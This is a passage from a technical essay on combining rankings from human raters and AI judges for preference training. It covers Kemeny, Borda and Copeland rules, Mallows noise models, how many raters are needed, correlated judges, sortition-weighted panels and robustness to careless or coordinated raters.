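and its solution is about 0.43. This corresponds to a rater who orders neighbouring responses correctly about 70% of the time. Taken alone, that suggests a fairly clear consensus with ordinary noise around it. The picture changes when the fit is set beside the actual rankings, here for 50 raters in the same proportions as the five:

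| Order | Distance from centre | Share under the fit | Expected among 50 | Actual among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, R, G | 0 | 43% | 21.6 | 30 |
| R, B, G | 1 | 19% | 9.3 | 0 |
| B, G, R | 1 | 19% | 9.3 | 0 |
| R, G, B | 2 | 8% | 4.0 | 20 |
| G, B, R | 2 | 8% | 4.0 | 0 |
| G, R, B | 3 | 3% | 1.7 | 0 |

The raters form two camps, and the central ranking describes only one of them. If everyone were making errors around that ranking, about 19 raters should be a single swap away from it, but none are. Also, 40% of raters hold the ranking R, G, B, to which the Mallows fit assigns a probability of only about 8%.

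Five raters are too few to establish this. Under the fitted model, at least two raters in five would submit R, G, B about 6% of the time, which is unusual but not extraordinary. For 20 or more raters in 50 to do so, the probability is below one in a billion. (How many raters a project needs for other purposes is a separate question.)

The misfit doesn't show why the camps exist. The two orders differ only in where they put B, so a display fault that hid half of B from 20 raters could have produced the same votes. But the developers would still know to look into response B.

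Some of the misfit is visible in the win shares. The model predicts that about 70% of raters prefer B to R, 70% prefer R to G, and 80% prefer B to G, but the actual figures are 60%, 100% and 60%. The win shares can't show that the same 20 people put both long answers above the short one. That takes whole rankings, or at least records of who made each comparison.

An even easier check is to compare the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny orders. Win shares in a Mallows population satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so all three methods should give the same order with enough raters. If the orders keep differing as the number of raters grows, a single Mallows model is the wrong description of the population.

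### Which rules are likelihood estimates

Kemeny's rule is the best estimate of a true order if Condorcet was right about how raters make mistakes. Other kinds of mistake might favour other rules. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore asked whether each common rule is a maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. They required only that raters be independent and follow the same model.

Given a suitable noise model, Borda can be a maximum likelihood estimator of either the single best response or the whole order. The same is true of every scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each position. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, can be a maximum likelihood estimator of the order but not of the winner. Neither Copeland's rule nor ranked pairs, the rule OpenAssistant used, can be a maximum likelihood estimator of either.

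Conitzer and Sandholm prove the result for Borda by constructing a noise model. For three responses whose true order is $c_1, c_2, c_3$, a ranking's probability is proportional to $3^{p_1} \times 2^{p_2}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the points it gives $c_1$ and $c_2$. The five raters gave R 7 points and B 6, so the probability of their votes is proportional to $3^7 \times 2^6$ if Borda's order (R, B, G) is true and $3^6 \times 2^7$ if Kemeny's (B, R, G) is. Borda's order is therefore 1.5 times as likely under this model, while Kemeny's is 2.3 times as likely under the fitted Mallows model. Which order the same votes support depends on the assumption about errors.

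For three responses, Borda's noise model somewhat oddly makes swapping the true best two more common than swapping the true worst two, in a ratio of 4 to 3. Under a Mallows model, the two mistakes are equally common. Developers could test which pattern holds on prompts with known answers. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are.

Conitzer and Sandholm's argument against the other rules uses two batches of rankings. If the same order is the most likely one given each batch, it must also be the most likely given both together, because the likelihood of the combined data is the product of the two likelihoods. A rule that can give one order for each batch and a different order for the combined data is therefore not a maximum likelihood estimate under any noise model of this kind. In their example, ranked pairs orders four options a, b, c, d in each batch but b,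 c, d, a when the batches are merged, so a falls from first to last. Copeland's rule also fails, in an example with five options where the top two change places.

#### Estimating only the best response

Sometimes only the best response matters. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, NVIDIA kept only the top answer to each chat prompt. The response ranked first in the most likely ordering is not always the one most likely to be best, and Young (1988) points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option.

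In the five-rater example, which response is most likely to be best depends on how noisy the raters are. Under a Mallows model with every true order equally likely beforehand, B comes first in two orders, at total distances of 4 and 9 from the votes, and R comes first in two others, at 5 and 6. If the raters are accurate, the order at distance 4 is by far the most likely, so B is more likely than R to be best. If they are very noisy, a difference of one or two in distance matters little, and R's two fairly close orders are together more likely than B's one close and one distant order. B and R are equally likely to be best when raters order neighbouring responses correctly about 59% of the time. At the fitted 70%, B is about 1.6 times as likely as R to be best.

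### Condorcet winners and irrelevant responses

If there is a Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule both put it first. Copeland's rule does so because no other response can win as many contests. For Kemeny's rule, Young's proof is that if the Condorcet winner were lower down, swapping it with the response immediately above it would reduce the total distance, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that response.

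Borda's rule offers no such guarantee, and changing the points for each place doesn't help. Condorcet's own example has 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21. But Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, Peter has the reverse, and both have 11 last places. Any scheme that gives more points for first place than for second therefore puts Paul ahead of Peter.

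Borda's rule is also easy to manipulate by adding options. Young describes 100 voters and three serious options, a, b and c, whose Borda order is b, a, c. Adding three weaker options, each of which loses to every serious option by majority vote, reverses the Borda order of the serious options to c, a, b. Their Kemeny order is a, b, c in both cases.

Under Kemeny's rule, withdrawing an option can change the order of the others only when the majority preferences form a cycle. In another of Condorcet's examples, 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Every option wins once, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. Kemeny's rule contradicts only the narrowest, a over b, which gives b, c, a. (Borda gives b, a, c.) If c were withdrawn, Kemeny's rule would rank a above b.

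Young shows that this can happen only to options with another option between them in the consensus. Removing options from the top or bottom of a Kemeny ranking never changes the order of the rest. Young calls this local independence of irrelevant alternatives, and proves that Kemeny's rule is the only one with this property and four standard ones, such as treating all voters alike and never contradicting a unanimous preference. Kenneth Arrow's theorem rules out full independence for any reasonable rule when there are three or more options.

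Local independence is useful for ranking groups of sampled responses. Such a group may contain a few plainly bad answers, and if these end up at the bottom of a Kemeny ranking, they don't affect the order of the good ones.

### Computing cost

Borda and Copeland scores require only a tally of the pairwise votes. Kemeny's rule requires a search over possible orders, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of responses. If the majorities form no cycles, the Kemeny ranking follows them. The search becomes difficult when many cycles overlap, because it has to find the set of majorities with the smallest total margin that can be overruled to break every cycle.

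Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even with few raters. With two, it is easy, because either rater's ranking is a Kemeny ranking. By 2019, researchers had proved hardness for every number of raters above two except three and five. Peters settled both remaining cases in July 2026 by proving that the problem is hard with three. The proof shows that a fast method for three rankings would also solve the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is known to be hard. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in about four hours, after an earlier run had produced one for five raters. Peters then simplified the argument with the help of AI models, and a version in the proof checker Lean confirms it. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result and showed that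 even checking whether a proposed order is a Kemeny ranking is hard with three raters.

Madarasi also shows that the problem becomes easy when more than two thirds of the raters agree on every pair, because the majorities then can't form a cycle. If three such majorities did form a cycle, fewer than a third of the raters would dissent from each, so at least one rater would agree with all three. That rater's own ranking would then have to be a cycle, which is impossible. With five raters, every pair must split 5–0 or 4–1 to meet this condition. If the required level of agreement is two thirds or lower, the problem is hard in the worst case, though particular cases can still be easy, like the five raters here with their two 3–2 splits.

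These results concern large sets of responses. Five responses have 120 possible orders, and the nine in InstructGPT's longest rankings have 362,880, which a computer can check quickly. The 16 responses that Nemotron 3 Nano generates per prompt have about 21 trillion orders, but a standard algorithm can find the best one without listing them all, by finding the best order for each of the 65,536 subsets of responses. In pipelines like these, collecting the judgments takes more resources than computing the consensus order. Developers can then compute both Kemeny and Borda orders for every prompt and inspect the prompts where the two differ.

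### Experiments on real rankings

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, tested the rules on human rankings of items whose correct order was known. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were paid ten cents each time they ranked four items. One task was to order sliding-tile puzzles by how many moves each was from its solution, and the other was to order pictures with slightly more than 200 dots by the number of dots. The researchers made the dot task harder by reducing the differences between the pictures. They made the puzzle task harder by choosing puzzles further from their solutions, while keeping the gaps between successive puzzles at three moves. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings per set, for a total of about 3,200 rankings per task.

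Before looking at the human data, Mao and colleagues simulated 100,000 groups of ten raters at each noise level. Borda was almost always the most accurate of the simple rules. Kemeny did slightly better than Borda only when raters followed Condorcet's model and ordered pairs correctly more than 60% of the time. With noisier raters, Borda made fewer mistakes than Kemeny even though Condorcet's model had generated the data. This is consistent with Young's result, because the ranking most likely to be exactly right does not always have the fewest expected errors.

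The results were different with human rankings. When the goal was to find the top item, Borda was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes. Plurality, which counts only first places and was the worst rule in the simulations, never came last. When the goal was to recover the whole order, plurality did clearly worse than Borda and Kemeny, and neither of those two consistently beat the other. A statistical model closely related to Bradley–Terry did about as well as both.

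Real raters evidently make different mistakes from simulated ones. Mao and colleagues had expected this for the puzzles, where some workers put in far more effort than others (a few wrote programs to solve them). They were more surprised to see it for the dots, where everyone estimated by eye. This is a reason to be wary of choosing a rule because it won in a simulation. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either Kemeny or Borda for ranking responses by correctness, so developers can choose between them on other grounds, such as how they want near-copies to count. If they need only the best response, asking each rater for a single favourite may be enough, and it is much cheaper than a full ranking.

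A newer experiment does favour Kemeny. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six GPT-4o and Claude models answer the same questions and then rank all six answers, with the names removed. They combined the six rankings for each question using several rules and compared the results with human preferences. On their main set of questions, Kemeny's average correlation with the human ranking was 0.367, against 0.342 for Copeland, 0.302 for Borda and 0.313 for the best single model's rankings.

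Kemeny also had a higher average correlation than Borda and Copeland on the nine other question sets, which included mathematics, coding and creative writing. However, Dodgson's method, which ranks each option by how few swaps would make it a Condorcet winner, did better than Kemeny on the coding questions and on the Chinese questions that GPT-4 had written.

The size of Kemeny's advantage is doubtful, however. Gao and colleagues also tested a rule they call Kendall aggregation, which is mathematically the same as Kemeny when every ranking is complete. Yet it scored lower than Kemeny on all ten sets, by an average of about 0.03. Kemeny's average lead over Borda was about 0.05. The two versions probably scored differently because their Kendall version discards any incomplete ranking, while their Kemeny version uses whatever comparisons the ranking contains. More than half of Kemeny's lead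 over Borda could therefore come from how the software handled incomplete rankings.

The human ranking in this experiment also came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit prompts and vote on models' answers. It ranks the six models overall, and nobody ranked the particular answers that the models were judging. If a usually weaker model wrote the best answer to a question, a rule that correctly put that answer first would score lower. The experiment therefore measures how well each rule recovers the models' overall reputation from one question at a time, whereas a developer needs to rank the responses to a single prompt by their own quality.

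## How many raters are needed, and drawn from whom

In the five-rater example, B beats R by 3 to 2, so one careless answer could have reversed the majority. More raters make this less likely, but how many a project needs depends on how noisy their rankings are and which rule combines them. Extra raters help less if they tend to make the same mistakes, and they don't correct the result if they come from the wrong population.

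### Sample sizes under Mallows noise

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) studied how many rankings a rule needs to recover the central ranking of a Mallows model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They proved that no rule needs fewer rankings than Kemeny's rule. They also proved that the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses for every rule that returns the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities form a complete order with no ties or cycles. These rules include Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs, but not Borda. No rule can improve on logarithmic growth.

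The proof starts with two responses, a and b, where a is higher in the central ranking. Take any ranking with a above b and swap the two. The new ranking is at least one step further from the centre, so it is at most $\phi$ times as likely. Adding up over all rankings, raters put b above a at most $\phi$ times as often as they put a above b. The expected margin for a, as a share of the raters, is therefore at least

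$$\delta = \frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

however many responses there are. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. With $n$ raters, it puts the chance that the majority on this pair is wrong or tied at no more than $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. For $K$ responses, the chance that any majority is wrong or tied is then at most

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\, e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

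(The exponent printed in the paper is four times too large, but this doesn't affect the logarithmic growth.)

Four responses make six pairs. Setting the bound to 5% and solving for $n$ gives $n \ge 2\ln(120)/\delta^2$. At a dispersion of 0.5, where raters order neighbouring responses correctly 67% of the time, $\delta$ is 1/3 and the bound requires 87 raters. At 0.8, where they do so 56% of the time, $\delta$ is 1/9 and the bound requires 776. The number of responses matters much less. At a dispersion of 0.5, going from four responses to 16 raises the number of raters required by the bound only from 87 to 141.

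The bound is loose. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly gives about 39 raters at 0.5 and 365 at 0.8, which are still large numbers for a single prompt.

The same reasoning applies if there is no true order and the raters are a random sample from a population whose members have different preferences. The margin $\delta$ is then the population's margin on a pair. If the population splits 60–40, about 67 raters are enough for the sample majority to match the population majority 95% of the time.

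Plurality is far less efficient than the majority-based rules at recovering a whole order. Under a Mallows model with dispersion $\phi$, each step down the central ranking multiplies a response's chance of being ranked first by $\phi$. With 16 responses and $\phi = 0.5$, only about one rater in 22,000 would rank either of the bottom two first, so first-place votes give almost no information about which of those two is better. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the number of rankings plurality needs to recover the whole order grows exponentially with the number of responses. Plurality is still suitable for finding the best response, since that response is the most likely to be ranked first.

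Borda's rule uses every position in a ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of rankings is enough for it, growing roughly with the square of the number of responses, but they don't prove that Borda needs that many. Their result covers any positional rule that gives each place more points than the next. The guarantee weakens as the steps between places become more unequal, so it is strongest for Borda, whose steps are equal.

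Asking raters to tick their favourites is easier than asking for full rankings, but the number of raters needed depends on how the number of ticks is set. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (2017) shows that if everyone ticks the same number of responses, the required number of raters again grows exponentially. Even perfectly accurate raters who all ticked their top four would give no information about the order within those four. If each rater is asked for a randomly chosen number of ticks, the required number of raters grows only polynomially.

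### How many raters current datasets have

Three to five ratings per item is common practice, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Some prompts in Meta's Community Alignment dataset have at least ten raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents that dataset and compares it with HH, an early Anthropic dataset, and PRISM, in which people from many countries scored models' answers in their own conversations. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports the size of MultiPref's rater pool.

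| Dataset | Raters per prompt or pair | Raters in total |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 115 |
| PRISM | 1 | 1,500 |
| MultiPref | 4 | 227 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | over 6,400 |
| Community Alignment | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 |

Most of these datasets use pairwise comparisons, so only one majority per prompt has to be right. If each rater is right two thirds of the time, it still takes about 23 raters for a 95% chance that the majority is right. With three raters, the majority is right 74% of the time. With ten, it is right 79% of the time, and the vote is tied another 14%.

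### Counting wins without a model

These figures assume a Mallows model or a known margin. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed a method that assumes neither. It compares random pairs of items and ranks the items by how many comparisons they win. They call it the Copeland method, but it recovers the Borda order because it counts wins in individual comparisons, not majorities.

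Suppose the aim is to find the top few of $K$ items, and each pair gets $R$ comparisons on average. Counting wins almost always succeeds if the score gap between the last item in the top group and the next one is at least $8\sqrt{\log K/(KR)}$. If the gap is less than $\frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\log K/(KR)}$, no method can guarantee a failure rate below one in seven. Counting is therefore as good as any method, up to a constant factor. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which corresponds to a factor of over 3,000 in the number of comparisons. These bounds show how the number of comparisons needed grows as the gap shrinks (halving the gap quadruples it), but they are too far apart to determine how many raters to hire.

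Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with a method built on the Bradley–Terry model, using 500 simulated items. Both methods were accurate when the data followed Bradley–Terry. When the data came from two groups with opposite preferences, counting always found the top quarter by Borda score and the Bradley–Terry method often failed. Counting also made fewer errors on three sets of real comparisons from Mechanical Turk workers, who judged piano notes, spelling mistakes and distances between cities.

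*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) proved that a correct parametric model reduces the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no win share is too close to zero. Developers who want a Borda order therefore lose little by counting wins instead of fitting a model. They still have to decide whether they want one, given how a Borda order treats near-copies.

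### What pooling across prompts can make up for

Developers can use so few raters per prompt because a reward model learns from all the prompts at once. If people generally prefer answers without invented facts, thousands of prompts with one rater each can teach the model this, even if many individual labels are wrong. Money may then be better spent on new prompts than on more labels for old ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result supporting this for large budgets, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

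Measuring how opinion is divided requires more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues used real ratings of safety and offensiveness to simulate comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a slightly worse one. On two of their three datasets, measures based on the whole spread of ratings could distinguish the models with only 1,000 ratings in total, but the best designs used 40 to 100 ratings on each of a few items.

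Pooling ratings also can't remove a bias that the raters share. If crowdworkers consistently favour long answers, training on more prompts will only make the reward model more confident in scoring long answers higher.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' labels in MultiPref, where two raters from each group judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each group agreed, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These pairs are probably easier than average, so the overall rate may be higher. Yet ranking the dataset's six models by win rate gave the same order with either group's labels.

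The six models kept the same ranking partly by luck, since switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two points and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that the same shifts would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter, especially for training, which uses the labels on individual pairs. Jha expects reward models to reproduce the groups' differences but tested only AI judges. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points.

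### Reporting the uncertainty

The bootstrap shows how easily a consensus ranking could have come out differently. Developers draw a new group of the same size from their actual raters, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the ranking, repeat the process perhaps a thousand times, and record how often each response lands in each place. For the five raters and Kemeny's rule, these rank-position probabilities are:

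| Response | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| R | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| G | 0% | 32% | 68% |

B is always first or last, but its average rank would not show this. With 50 raters in the same proportions, B comes first in 90% of resamples and last in 6%, and the other 4% are ties.

Resampling should draw whole raters, each with all of their comparisons. Someone who dislikes bullet points will reject them on every prompt, and resampling single comparisons treats each rejection as independent evidence. Pandita and colleagues measured the effect on DICES, a dataset in which the same 123 people rated 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, one comparison of models had a p-value of 0.019 when they resampled ratings separately within each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept track of people across conversations. On a dataset of social media comments, keeping track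 of which raters shared a batch raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

The bootstrap is of little use on a single prompt with three raters, because if all three agree, every resample gives the same order and the estimated uncertainty is zero. It can also be unreliable when responses are nearly tied. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which builds tables of rank-position probabilities for model leaderboards, draws fewer tasks in each resample than the leaderboard contains. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) instead tests every pair of models, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. Among six models, one with two significantly better rivals and one significantly worse could rank anywhere from third to fifth.

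### Raters who make the same mistakes

If the average correlation between raters' errors is $\rho$, then $n$ raters give about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten AI judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, which means that any number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even stronger effect, with nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

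Using judges from different companies may add little independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which gave the three an effective sample size of about 1.4 judges. Their majority was still right on 93% of pairs, against 60% for the ten-judge panel of open models (counting ties as errors). A panel can have a larger effective sample size and still be less accurate, but the measure helps prevent overconfidence. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent in groups of 100 pairs, they found a significant difference in up to 28% of cases where a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

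The formula also applies to repeated judgments by one person. Suppose 40 contractors each make 1,000 comparisons, and any two errors by the same contractor have a correlation of only 0.01. The 40,000 comparisons then provide as much information as about 3,600 independent ones.

Human raters may influence each other if they discuss difficult cases. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, modelled people who form their opinions by averaging what they learn from talking to their contacts. With enough people, rules that follow pairwise majorities still recover the true order, provided that nobody with many contacts relies too heavily on a few of them. Borda's rule can fail because some responses are harder to judge than others, not because people talk to each other. A worse response can then get a higher average Borda score than a better one, even though most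 people rank the two correctly.

In the worst case, everyone copies the same person. Procaccia and colleagues point out that no reasonable rule that ignores who cast each vote can then reliably find the truth. A project would be in a similar position if all its raters asked the same chatbot which answer was better.

### Which population the raters represent

If the consensus is meant to estimate a correct answer, the best raters are the most accurate ones, and they need not resemble the public. If it is meant to summarise preferences, developers have to decide whose preferences count and sample those people. Having many raters, or raters from 77 countries and regions as HelpSteer3-Preference does, doesn't by itself make the pool representative of any population. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each of five countries.

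Even a representative sample can only choose among the responses on offer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in those five countries and found that their choices varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The responses of 21 language models varied much less. When a model wrote four independent responses to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Models trained on the more varied responses also learned the intended values far better, although an AI judge chose the preferred responses in that experiment.

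### Does a representative panel change the model?

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery that has to meet demographic quotas. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to preference training, in a method they call DemPO. They used the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons and set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

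They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on four versions of the data:

- Full PRISM used every comparison, with equal weight.
- Hard Panel used only the comparisons from one panel of 145, giving each member equal weight.
- Soft Panel used all 1,394 raters, but weighted each by the probability that the lottery would select them.
- US-Rep used a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US.

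All four models trained for the same number of steps. The evaluation used a 75-clause list of principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause. For each question, it then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained base model five times, with the answers in a random order, which gave 15,000 rankings.

| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score | Plackett–Luce score |
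|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 0.615 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 0.530 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 0.501 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 0.482 | −0.070 | 0.026 |
| Base | none | none | 0.372 | −0.432 | −0.584 |

Plackett–Luce extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. In the paper, it gives the same order as the other five methods (Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry and Mallows). Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the paper's Copeland score is total wins minus total losses, which is the Borda score on a different scale, and Mallows and Kemeny always agree.

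In direct comparisons, Hard Panel beat Full PRISM 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat Full PRISM only 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The five models ranked in the same order at both Llama sizes, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Soft Panel's small gain makes it doubtful that representativeness explains Hard Panel's large gain. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel loss is the average of the Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore target the same population, so if representativeness were the main cause, the two models would probably have performed about equally well.

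Training also made about 20 passes over the Hard Panel data, compared with two over the Full PRISM data. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models for fewer steps, so that their weights changed about as much as those of the other models. The models ranked in the same order and the gaps between them shrank slightly, but training still made about 12 passes over the Hard Panel data. The comparison didn't include a model trained in the same way on data from 145 randomly chosen PRISM raters, which would help to separate the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset.

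The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. The quotas covered each attribute separately, so the panel could meet its quotas for young people and for religious people but still have too few young religious people.

Finally, Hard Panel relied on a single panel drawn by lottery, and a different panel could have produced a noticeably different model. In a simple random sample of 145 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for 1,394 people. The confidence intervals don't account for variation between panels, because Sana and colleagues resampled the judge's rankings and the questions but not the raters or the panel. Training a model on each of several panels would show how much of Hard Panel's lead was due to chance in who was selected.

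## Limiting the damage from careless and corrupted rankings

A panel drawn from the right population can still include people who click at random, people who share a bad habit, and people who coordinate their votes to push one response up. Random answers mostly weaken a consensus ranking, but shared habits and coordinated votes can change its order.

### Random answers, shared bias and coordinated corruption

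Suppose a fifth of the raters submit rankings chosen uniformly at random. A random ranking is equally likely to put any two responses in either order, so on average every pairwise margin shrinks by a fifth and none changes sign. A 60–40 split becomes 58–42. Random rankings also give every response the same expected number of Borda points and add the same expected distance to every order's Kemeny total. The expected order therefore stays the same under all the rules.

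If a fifth of raters answer at random, a 60–40 majority shrinks to 58–42, and identifying it 95% of the time takes roughly 105 raters instead of 67. A Mallows fit still finds the right central ranking but overestimates the careful raters' dispersion. With three responses and a true dispersion of 0.5, the random raters raise the fitted value to about 0.58.

Careless answers aren't always random, though. Some raters may leave the responses in the order they appear on screen. Their rankings are random if the software shuffles that order for each rater, but if everyone sees the same order, these raters all favour the response at the top.

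Bias shared by many raters can reverse the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two common examples: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers that are wrong. If careful raters choose a short correct answer over a long incorrect one 70% of the time, and a share $s$ of all raters always choose the longer answer, the correct one gets $0.7(1-s)$ of the votes. It loses its majority once $s$ passes about 29%.

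The dispersion in a Mallows fit can't be used to detect this problem. With careful raters only, the fitted dispersion for the two answers is 0.43. If 60% of raters always choose the longer answer, which is wrong, it gets 72% of the votes and the fitted dispersion falls to 0.39, which looks like a slightly stronger consensus.

Coordinated raters do the most damage because they can choose the most harmful rankings. In the earlier example with 50 raters, 30 submit B, R, G and 20 submit R, G, B. If six of the 30 submit R, G, B instead, the Kemeny ranking changes from B, R, G to R, G, B, and response B falls from first to last. If the same six had answered at random, B would still beat R by 27 to 23 on average. The attack raises the fitted dispersion from 0.43 to 0.54, an increase that could easily be mistaken for ordinary noise.

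### The breakdown function

Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure this vulnerability with a breakdown function. It gives the smallest share of the data that an attacker must change to move the consensus by a given distance:

$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\{\varepsilon > 0 : \text{changing a share } \varepsilon \text{ can move the consensus by at least } \delta\}$$

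Here $\delta$ is the Kendall tau distance as a share of all pairs, so a complete reversal is 1. A single breakdown point would be too crude for rankings, because swapping two neighbours is much less serious than reversing the whole order. For the 50 raters, the numbers that an attacker must control are as follows:

| Pairs reversed | Kemeny | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 6 raters (12%) | 3 raters (6%) |
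| At least 2 of 3 | 6 raters (12%) | 17 raters (34%) |
| All 3 | 26 raters (52%) | 18 raters (36%) |

The Borda ranking is easier to disturb slightly, because R leads B by only 10 points and an attacker who changes one rater's ranking from R, G, B to B, G, R cuts that lead by four. The Kemeny ranking is easier to disturb moderately, because the same six raters decide B's contests against both R and G. But the Kemeny ranking is harder to reverse completely, because all 50 raters prefer R to G.

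Goibert and colleagues' upper bound for Kemeny comes from one particular attack, which reverses the rankings of raters who had submitted the consensus itself. Write $D(\sigma)$ for the raters' average distance to an order $\sigma$, and $c$ for the Kemeny ranking. Each reversed ranking moves away from $c$ and towards its opposite, so $\sigma$ draws level with $c$ once the attacker has reversed a share

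$$s = \frac{D(\sigma) - D(c)}{2\,d(\sigma, c)}$$

of the raters. For R, G, B the average distance is 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the Kemeny ranking, and the two orders are 2 apart. That makes $s$ 10%, so five raters produce a tie and the sixth breaks it. To move the consensus far, a distant order must beat every order near $c$ as well as $c$ itself, and the full theorem allows for this. The attack also needs enough raters who hold the ranking $c$.

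The lower bound also applies to medians based on other distances, including Borda's. For any two orders, it equals the current gap in average distance divided by the most that corrupted rankings could change that gap. No attack smaller than the bound can succeed. For Kemeny, the two bounds are close.

In a four-item example from Goibert and colleagues, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. They also compared Kemeny with Borda and with a median based on the sum of absolute rank differences, and none of the three was the most robust at every level of damage. They plotted only lower bounds for Borda and the median, but in the 50-rater table, which has exact numbers, the more robust method also changes with the level of damage.

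How robust a ranking is depends heavily on the data. If raters are spread almost evenly over all the orders, a tiny change in the data can reverse the Kemeny ranking. If nearly everyone submits the same order, it takes a large attack to change the result. An intermediate case is probably more typical of good responses. The raters agree on everything except the order of two neighbours, and a very small change is enough to swap those two.

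### Merging near-ties into buckets

A strict ranking has to put one of two nearly tied responses ahead of the other. Goibert and colleagues instead allow ties by using a bucket ranking, an ordered list of groups with no order inside each group. Searching all bucket rankings for the best would take even longer than finding a Kemeny ranking, so they start from the Kemeny ranking and merge neighbours into groups.

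The obvious method merges the closest pair first and continues as long as every win share inside a bucket stays within a chosen distance of 50%. Suppose the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D, where C beats D with 51% of the raters, B beats C with 52%, and B beats D with 70%. With a limit of 52%, the method merges C and D but then can't add B, because B's win share over D is too high. It can't produce a ranking that ties only B and C at any limit.

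Their preferred algorithm, Downward Merge, works the other way round:

1. Find every pair of buckets that could merge, along with everything between them, without breaking the limit.
2. Among those, choose the pair whose merged bucket would contain the most lopsided win share.
3. Merge the two buckets and everything between them, and repeat until no permitted merge remains.

Downward Merge ties B and C when the limit is 52%. As the limit varies, it can produce four different bucket rankings in this example, compared with two for the obvious method.

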